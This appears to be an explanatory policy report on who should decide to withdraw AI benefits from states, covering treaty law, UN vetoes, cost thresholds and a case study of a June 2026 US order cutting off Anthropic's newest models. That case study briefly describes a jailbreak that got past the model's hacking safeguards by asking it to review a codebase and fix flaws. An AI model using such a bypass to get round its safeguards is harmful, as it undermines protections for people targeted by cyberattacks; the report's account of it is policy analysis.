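# Who decides when a state loses AI benefits: providers, treaty bodies or independent verifiers

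## The decision to withdraw AI benefits and who could make it

Conditional AI benefit sharing is a proposed kind of bargain between states. One state, the recipient, accepts limits on AI, such as a ceiling on the computing power it uses to train any single model, and lets others check that it complies. In return it receives advanced chips, cloud computing, access to leading AI models or money, and it loses some or all of these if it breaks the limits. The provider is the state or company that supplies the benefits and can stop supplying them.

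No agreement yet exists that gives states AI benefits on condition that they keep to its terms. If governments write one, they will have to settle who judges whether a recipient has broken the terms and who may then withdraw the benefits. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from older agreements on nuclear technology, chemical weapons, emissions and trade. Some comes from recent cut-offs of AI, such as the US order of June 2026 that led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its newest models.

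In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) set out the case for attaching conditions to benefits. All states may gain from common safety standards, yet each has some reason to ignore them, and a state with a young AI industry may stay out for fear of holding that industry back. Benefits that depend on taking part give states a reason to join. As a precedent, the study cites Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain the danger of weapons. Sharing might also slow an AI race, because a state that trusts a promise of shared gains may do better by investing less in its own AI than by entering a race it could lose.

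The threat of withdrawal works only if the recipient believes that it will lose the benefit if it cheats and keep it if it complies. A decider that is too weak to act lets the recipient cheat with little risk, while one that acts arbitrarily gives it little reason to comply.

### Which benefits a provider can stop

Access to a model over the internet is the easiest benefit to withdraw, because the model runs on the provider's computers and the provider can refuse requests. Companies already restrict access by country. According to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria in January 2025. Some users get around such restrictions with virtual private networks, which disguise where a request comes from, but this would be harder for a ministry or a hospital system than for a single subscriber.

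Cloud computing, the rental of processors in someone else's data centre, works in much the same way, because the provider can expand, reduce or end access remotely. The provider could also classify the jobs on its machines to check that nobody is using shared capacity to train a high-risk model, in which case it would be both inspector and enforcer.

Chips, by contrast, keep working once they are installed in a data centre on the recipient's soil, so the provider can only withhold future deliveries. Future chips might have built-in controls that restrict their use after the sale, but Dennis and colleagues judge that such controls still need substantial research. A donor of money can likewise withhold the next instalment but cannot recover what the recipient has spent.

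A provider cannot take back some AI benefits once it has given them. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy and run the model without permission. Dennis and colleagues say it is practically impossible to restrict or recall capabilities that have spread this widely. Teaching engineers to build AI systems is also irreversible, because they keep the skill. A provider can therefore offer weights and teaching as a reward for joining an agreement, but it cannot later threaten to withdraw them.

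A provider worried about cheating will prefer to offer cloud and model access, while a recipient worried about arbitrary cut-offs will ask for chips, weights and training. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, take the recipients' side. They expect benefit sharing on its present course to deepen reliance on the United States and China, and suggest that a country with a large market, such as India, might use that market to demand the means to build frontier systems locally as well as access to foreign ones.

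### Four steps and three possible deciders

Withdrawing a benefit involves four steps. Suppose a recipient has promised not to train any model with more than an agreed amount of computing, and a rival government accuses it of breaking that promise. Somebody first has to establish how much computing a certain data centre used, and for what. Somebody then has to make the determination, the formal judgement that these facts amount to a breach and not, say, to a permitted exception or an accounting error. Next, somebody has to order the withdrawal, which means choosing what to stop, how much of it and for how long; even a proven breach may call for only a warning or a partial cut. Finally, somebody has to carry out the order by closing accounts or refusing an export licence.

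Three main candidates could carry out these tasks. The provider can act fastest and often knows a good deal about how the recipient uses what it supplies, but it has its own interests. A treaty body, an organ of member states that decides by vote, can represent more than one government, but its members also have allies and customers to consider. An independent verifier, made up of inspectors or experts who take no instructions from governments, is the natural choice for establishing facts. It is much less certain that states would also let it make the determination or order a penalty against one of them.

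Different actors can take the four steps. Inspectors might establish the facts, a council of states might make the determination and order the withdrawal, and the provider might carry it out. Draft AI treaties divide the work in several ways. No treaty can easily take the last step away from the provider, which physically or legally controls the supply. The provider can therefore cut off a recipient without any finding, or ignore an order to do so. Giving the earlier steps to other actors still makes a cut-off without a ruling easy to recognise as a breach of the agreement.

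### Wrongful withdrawals and missed violations

Whoever decides will usually have incomplete evidence and can make two kinds of error. The first is a wrongful withdrawal, which takes the benefit from a state that kept its word. The resulting harm, W, includes interrupted services and lost business in the recipient country, as well as other recipients' loss of trust in the promise of benefits. The second is a missed violation, which leaves the benefit with a state that cheated. The harm in this case, M, includes the damage from the forbidden AI work and the encouragement to other states to cheat.

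Let p be the probability, on the available evidence, that the recipient has broken its obligations. Withdrawing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × M. A neutral decider, one that counts both costs in full wherever they fall, withdraws when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × W. Rearranged, the condition is:

p > W / (W + M)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that punishing an innocent state does 30 units of damage (W) and missing a violation does 70 (M). The neutral decider then withdraws benefits once the probability of a violation passes 30/(30 + 70), or 30%. That threshold is well short of certainty because missing a violation does more than twice as much damage.

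If the provider decides, it may discount the harm from a wrongful withdrawal, because most of that harm falls on people in another country. Suppose it counts only half, 15 instead of 30. Its threshold drops to 15/85, about 18%. Suppose also that the cut-off gives it leverage in another dispute, worth 10 whether or not the recipient cheated. The provider now withdraws when 70p exceeds 15(1 − p) − 10, or when p exceeds 5/85, about 6%. At that threshold it would cut off a state that is very probably innocent, and it could do so without lying about the evidence.

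The bias can also make a provider too slow to withdraw benefits. If the recipient is a good customer and a cut-off would cost the provider 20 in lost sales instead of gaining it 10 in leverage, the threshold rises to 35/85, about 41%, and the provider lets violations pass that a neutral decider would punish. The same government might be too quick to cut off one recipient and too slow with another. The threshold also depends on the kind of benefit. If stopping the next shipment of chips would avert only half the damage from a violation, because the installed chips keep running, even the neutral threshold rises from 30% to 30/65, or about 46%.

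Nobody can measure W or M precisely for a real AI agreement, so the direction of these shifts is more reliable than their size. That direction is consistent with the concerns of Dennis and colleagues, who expect that leading AI states may use control over AI resources to extract concessions, as states with control over oil or financial infrastructure do now. They describe two ways this could happen. A state could introduce new trade controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease them in return for a deal that mainly protects its own lead. A fair arrangement could also become coercive over time if the recipient builds public services and industries on foreign models, and the provider later threatens to revoke access unless the recipient adopts a policy it has refused.

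Providers may also renege. A recipient that had planned around the benefit could then be more vulnerable than if it had never received any. Reliance also increases W. If W grew from 30 to 70, a neutral decider would want a probability of 50% before withdrawing. But reliance also increases the leverage a provider gains from threatening to withdraw, so the provider's threshold and the neutral one can diverge as the agreement ages.

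Dennis and colleagues argue from incentives and do not document a case of a provider using a benefit-sharing agreement this way. They add that a provider with geopolitical aims may see an advantage in the dependence that recipients consider a danger. As a remedy, they propose commitment and accountability mechanisms but do not say who would run them.

### When one member can block a decision

Giving the decision to a treaty body dilutes the interests of any single provider, but it can introduce a veto, which lets one member block a decision that the others support. Suppose, again as an illustration, that five members hold a veto and each has an independent 20% chance of using it. The chance that none of them does is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the benefit continues about two times in three, however good the evidence. With M at 70, the expected loss under such a body is about 47 even when a violation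 is certain, which is more than the full loss from a wrongful withdrawal.

The UN Security Council is the best-known body of this type. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, as the United Nations' *Voting System* explains, a substantive decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and a negative vote by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States defeats it. An abstention by one of these five members does not block a decision. They also cannot veto procedural decisions, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods*, but an order to withdraw benefits would hardly count as procedural.

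A member of the UN Security Council that is party to a dispute must abstain only when the Council acts under the Charter's provisions on peaceful settlement. It does not have to abstain from votes on binding enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a permanent member could vote on a penalty in its own case. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers and the most likely providers, are both permanent members, so each could veto a withdrawal that the other wanted.

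In practice, vetoes are neither independent nor equally likely. The *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists 320 vetoes against 265 proposals up to April 2026. Since 1990, Russia has cast 42, the United States 27 and China 19, while France and the United Kingdom have cast none. If the illustration keeps the 20% chance for three members and sets the other two at zero, the decision passes 51% of the time. That average is a poor guide to any particular recipient's chances, because a recipient with a protector among the three can expect to avoid withdrawal almost every time, while one without may have no veto to protect it.

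Vetoes defeated seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986, according to the *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. There were four vetoes in 2025, the fewest since 2021 according to a United Nations review of that year's practice. These counts leave out what Security Council Report calls the "pocket veto", when members drop or weaken a draft because they expect a permanent member to block it. Such cases seldom leave a written record, so nobody knows how many there are.

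Other UN members have tried to discourage vetoes through two measures that leave the veto itself in place. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto to debate the matter, unless it is already holding an emergency session on it. In March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft resolution to revive the duty to abstain, which the Council has not applied for decades.

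A treaty could instead reverse the default, so that the benefit stops unless the members vote to continue it. Under this reverse veto, a blocked vote would no longer protect the recipient. But with the same five members, each with the same 20% chance of blocking a vote, a vote to continue would fail two times out of three, and innocent recipients would lose the benefit because of the deadlock.

### The legal default when a treaty names no decider

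If an AI agreement did not specify who decides, general international law would apply, and the outcome would depend first on whether the provider owed the benefit. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law, addressed this in its 2001 articles on state responsibility and in their commentary, *Countermeasures*. Ending a voluntary aid programme is retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, so a state may do it without a prior breach by the other side. A provider that shares chips voluntarily may therefore stop for any reason. The recipient gains legal protection only when a treaty obliges the provider to share them.

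Where the duty exists, Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) provides one way out of it. The article applies to a material breach, meaning either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A late report would probably not qualify, but a secret training run above the agreed ceiling probably would. In a treaty between two states, the other party may invoke the breach to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it.

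With more parties, the rules multiply:

- All the other parties may suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement, which in effect gives each of them a veto.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state.
- Any other party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, if a breach by one radically changes the position of all.

An agreement on AI limits could well fit the last of these rules, since each state's restraint makes sense only while the others hold back. But a state that used this rule to suspend the whole treaty would also free itself from its own limits, which could harm the agreement more than the original breach.

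The procedure is slow. A state must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons, and wait at least three months unless the case is especially urgent. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side can start conciliation, which produces a non-binding report. Neither side has an automatic right to take a disputed breach to court. A provider that knows of a violation and carries on as before risks losing the right to invoke it, so it has a reason to act early. The United Nations convention covers only treaties between states, so it does not apply to a supply contract between a recipient and an AI company.

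The other route is countermeasures, which allow a state injured by another's wrongful act to temporarily stop performing one of its obligations towards that state, in order to bring it back into compliance. Under the Commission's conditions, the injured state must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It must stop once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides. The Security Council does not count as such a court because it is a political organ.

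No one has to confirm the breach beforehand. In *Countermeasures*, the Commission accepts that a state will act on its own assessment, but "at its own risk", because it becomes the wrongdoer if it has misjudged. In a case from the 1970s, France refused to let an American airline change to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, and the United States ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators found the US response harsher than the French measure but not clearly disproportionate. In a later case, Hungary abandoned its share of a joint dam project on the Danube without justification, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. Five years later, in 1997, the International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate and therefore unlawful. A recipient that lost its AI services could wait as long for a ruling,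 if it found a court with jurisdiction.

The default rules also allow states to apply pressure across unrelated subjects. A countermeasure need not concern the obligation that the other state broke, although a close link makes it easier to defend as proportionate. In principle, a provider could suspend AI benefits over a breach of a fisheries treaty. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, the United States and other Western countries immediately suspended the landing rights of the Polish and Soviet airlines, disregarding the suspension procedures in their own aviation treaties. The Commission acknowledged that countermeasures are open to abuse and that inequality between states increases the risk. A small recipient has the same legal right to retaliate as a large provider, but it seldom has anything comparable to withhold.

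States can contract out of these rules. Under Article 60, a treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence, and special rules likewise override the general rules on countermeasures. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, have agreed that even a member that has proved a breach must obtain authorisation before it retaliates.

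## The June 2026 US order that cut off Anthropic's newest models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's AI models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The department needed no outside authorisation, and it lifted the restriction 18 days later. This is the clearest case so far of a provider state withdrawing AI access alone, although it did not do so to punish a breach. Foreign users lost access because of a reported flaw in Anthropic's safeguards. They had promised the US government nothing, and their conduct was not at issue, apart from a reported suspicion about one Chinese-linked group. The case therefore shows how fast a provider can act and how little it has to explain, but it is weak evidence of how well a provider judges a recipient's compliance.

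### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests on subjects such as hacking and pass them to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5 and heard no objection.

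Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

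The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that officials called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic kept them running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

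Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic would need a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

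Nobody regained access for two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. As of 30 June, however, Anthropic was still working out with the government when its remaining Mythos 5 partners, including the foreign ones, would regain access.

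Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company did and promised. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, at the price of stopping more harmless coding requests. It also promised to:

- give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, so that they can test them before release;
- report serious jailbreaks quickly;
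- devote staff and computing power to joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

The classifier dealt with the reported flaw. The promises went well beyond it, although Anthropic says they partly reflect work it was already doing with the government.

### A licence to answer a prompt

Lutnick used export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad, usually by publishing a rule. With an "is informed" letter, the department instead privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement applies at once, with no public comment. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related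 to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

That breadth fits poorly with the regulation Lutnick cited. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to people of every nationality and did not identify any such use. He also cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent him twelve questions, including whether he had carried out the consultation and given the public notice that this statute requires, in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

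A more basic dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When somebody in Paris sends Fable 5 a prompt, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only an answer crosses the border. For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as exporting it to their home country. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a prompt releases the technology. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release. Its deemed-export rule also exempts compiled software, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

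The government could reply that access does eventually transfer technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It could instead treat the answers themselves as the export, since the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this second theory arguable, but it would justify blocking only dangerous answers. To block all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

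Rozenshtein judged the order's legal basis plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which supports the sceptics because the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

### Two accounts of the danger

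David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, gave the government's account on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. He added that Anthropic had lobbied for regulating Mythos as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

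Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of these vulnerabilities, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too.

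Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

The government has offered little in reply. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Pressed on whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the work of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Yet according to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have one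 dangerous gap, so the officials may have been right to worry on 12 June, but it is hard to tell which evaluation Kessler meant.

Critics suspected that the order had more to do with an older dispute than with the jailbreak. Anthropic had refused Pentagon contract terms that allowed use for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation (OPB, *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, 2026). After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events were proving the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Sacks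 denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes.

Some of the evidence supports him. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, when security officials were uneasy about how widely Anthropic was sharing Mythos. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to hold back a new model as well. Anthropic had also publicized the danger. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Because Lutnick gave no reasons, outsiders cannot determine which motive prevailed or easily tell a justified order from a vindictive one.

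### Notice, evidence and review

The rules on countermeasures did not bind the Commerce Department, because the United States had not promised anyone abroad access to Fable 5, but their requirements of notice and negotiation are a useful standard for judging the order. Anthropic had less than a day's notice, even by the officials' account, and foreign customers had none. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence, and it had to work out which report had prompted the order.

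There was also no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack would take, and how easily others could obtain the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models gave the same help. But the suppliers are writing the scale, and Anthropic proposes to use it to guide its own response. It has not proposed a score at which a government should cut off access.

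The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter, such as the June order, does not need their formal sign-off and that the order had no interagency review. The House members asked who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria.

The remaining check outside the government was a court. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, after negotiating with Anthropic. Negotiation ended the controls in eighteen days, compared with five years for the Danube case, but it produced no impartial finding on whether the order had been justified.

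### The case for letting the provider decide

Despite these faults, there is a serious case for leaving the decision to the provider, first because a provider can act quickly. A flaw in a widely used model could do great damage within hours. Little more than a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the shutdown, and few treaty bodies could have gathered evidence and voted in that time.

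Acting quickly is most valuable when the cut-off is brief. If a pause of a few days does 5 units of damage to an innocent recipient, instead of the 30 in the earlier illustration, and still prevents all 70 units of damage from a missed violation, the neutral threshold falls from 30% to 5/75, or about 7%. A provider can then reasonably act on weak evidence, as long as the pause stays short. Lutnick's order had no end date, so people who relied on the models could not assume the damage would be small. The cut-off was also wider than the order required, because Anthropic had no time to find a way to keep its American users connected.

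Governments also hold intelligence they cannot show a council of foreign states without exposing their sources. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that US officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If they had good grounds, the order looks much more reasonable. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks. The evidence outsiders know about was a company's test report, which did not need such secrecy. Moussouris had read it and formed a view by the day after the order.

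A third argument is that a provider has to answer for harm done with its own technology. If criminals had used Fable 5 to attack a bank, people would have blamed Washington, and no treaty body would have shared the blame. But the order did not fit the danger well, because it left American criminals free to use the jailbreak while barring foreigners who were using the model to protect their own systems. For the tasks in Amazon's report, foreigners could still use Kimi K2.7, which Lutnick's letter did not cover. The cut-off also did harm. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5, and none of them could hold a US official to account for its loss.

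No outsider could veto or correct the order, and the Commerce Department got what it wanted within hours. Anthropic could bargain because it was worth almost a trillion dollars and because, as Rozenshtein noted at the time, a long ban might have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. A small recipient state would have much less to bargain with.

The episode supports a narrower power than the one Lutnick used. A provider could suspend access immediately, for a fixed number of days, while someone else examines the evidence. Days before the order, Amodei had proposed a related division of work, in which the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

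### What the company decides for itself

Anthropic had been choosing who could use Mythos for months before the government stepped in. In April, under its Project Glasswing programme, it gave an early version to 12 American technology and finance companies, then to about 40 more in consultation with US security agencies. It later sent the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, which damaged their trust in the company, according to the Washington Post report.

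One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. Other news reports suggest that this was SK Telecom, which says there is no basis for linking it to China. The incident resembles the withdrawal of a benefit under an AI agreement more closely than the June order does, because it involved suspicion of a named recipient.

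AI companies also often set country-by-country limits on their services themselves. Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out when Lutnick extended the ban to allies. A company can remove a country from its supported list without finding that the country did anything wrong, and the country's government has no treaty right to object. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Reddie warns that AI companies are becoming the gatekeepers of strategically important technology, although their commercial incentives do not necessarily match public aims.

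The state can still force a company to cut off supply. Anthropic could turn down the officials' request, but it could not lawfully ignore the licence requirement that followed. The state cannot use an export licence to force a company to supply foreigners, because a licence only permits supply. If the United States promised another country access to leading models, it would also need a contract or a law obliging a company to provide it.

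### Model reviews and chip rules since June

Ten days before the order, on 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for new models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the text said it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. After the government cut off Anthropic's newest models, companies had reason to doubt that the framework was voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes the result in the title of *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*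 (2026).

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. A state negotiating for access to American models would need to know both before accepting limits in return.

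No public criteria govern the next "is informed" letter about a model. Members of Congress have introduced two bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants that power to be temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress.

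For chips, the government has written public rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The licence applies to the chip rather than its remote use, which avoids the question that made the Anthropic order doubtful. Companies can comment on the rule, but only after it has taken effect.

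The rule still leaves the provider to judge other states. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. The Commerce Secretary can add further countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider penalties against them, including import restrictions. It can decide which countries those are without an outside finding.

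## Fear that access will be used as pressure in unrelated disputes

A provider that is the sole judge of compliance can threaten to withdraw AI benefits to get something unrelated to AI, such as a trade concession, a piece of territory or a vote at the United Nations. It can state the link openly, or it can raise doubts about the recipient's compliance during the other dispute and leave the recipient to guess what would resolve them.

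A disguised threat is harder to answer than an open one. Suppose a provider accuses a recipient of exceeding its training limit a week after the two governments quarrel over tariffs. The recipient knows that it stayed within the limit, but not why the provider is accusing it. It should invite inspectors into its data centres if the provider has misread the evidence, but inspections will change nothing if the provider really wants lower tariffs. Other governments do not even know whether the recipient stayed within the limit, because a recipient that had cheated would also call the accusation a pretext.

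The five countries that the US chip rule of November 2026 singles out are in roughly this position. The risk of resale may be the only reason the rule singles them out, but their governments have no outside finding to check that against.

There is no AI agreement to study, so the closest evidence comes from four episodes since 2025 that link access to American technology with another dispute.

### Ukraine's satellite internet and its minerals

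Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, has connected Ukraine and its army since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In February 2025 the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine for a share of its critical minerals, and President Volodymyr Zelensky turned down a first proposal. Shalal and Roulette, citing three unnamed sources in *US could cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink internet services over minerals*, reported that American officials then brought up Ukraine's access to Starlink. One source said the Ukrainians were told on 20 February, when Zelensky met the US envoy Keith Kellogg, that they faced an imminent shutoff without a deal.

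Musk called the Reuters report false and accused the news agency of lying. Goncharova notes in *Musk denies US threat to cut Starlink over Ukraine minerals deal* that he offered no evidence. The White House and SpaceX did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Whatever officials said, Ukraine kept its service. According to Fortune (2026), Ukraine still relied on Starlink in August 2026, and Zelensky was seeking Musk's permission to use it for attacks inside Russia.

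Ukraine's April 2025 minerals agreement with the United States is poor evidence that a threat to Starlink worked, because Starlink was only part of what Ukraine stood to lose. Trump wanted the minerals in return for American financial support for the war.

If the sources are right, the officials did not even claim that Ukraine had misused the service. The officials were also bargaining with a private company's product. Musk had curtailed Ukraine's access in the autumn of 2022, as he grew more critical of how Kyiv was handling the war, so Ukraine had to worry that either the company or its home government would restrict access.

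Ukraine also had no good substitute for Starlink. Less than two weeks after the Reuters report, the European satellite operator Eutelsat was discussing a replacement with the EU, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Reuters* (2025). Eutelsat said it could match Starlink's coverage in Europe and deploy quickly, but it had about 600 satellites in low orbit to Starlink's 7,000. Well over a year later, Ukraine had not replaced Starlink.

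### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. Its investigations in Afghanistan and the Palestinian territories angered the US government, and on 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Americans and US companies may not provide technology or other services to anyone under these sanctions.

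Khan then lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. In May 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) reported that court staff had told the Associated Press that Microsoft cancelled the address. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had cut off the court. By his account in Techzine, Microsoft stayed in contact with the court over the disconnection of Khan's account and never stopped serving the court itself. Both accounts could be true, since a company can keep serving an organisation while one user loses his account.

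Members of the British parliament pressed Microsoft on this at a February 2026 hearing, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, said that the court had decided to end Khan's service in response to the sanctions. Martin Wrigley, one of the members, replied that Khan had no reason to give up his own account, and that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions. "We did," Milward answered, before repeating that the court switches its own users on and off. His answers leave it unclear how much choice the court had. But he did not dispute that Khan lost the account because of the sanctions, which had nothing to do with how Khan used his email.

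The sanctions had spread to eight judges and two deputy prosecutors by December 2025. A company that breaks them risks fines, and individuals can go to prison for up to twenty years. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the website Justice Info, describes the danger of "overcompliance", in which companies that fear these penalties cancel more than the law requires. Anthropic's cut-off of its American users in June 2026 was similar. If a company has to guess where an order's limits are, even a narrow order can do widespread damage.

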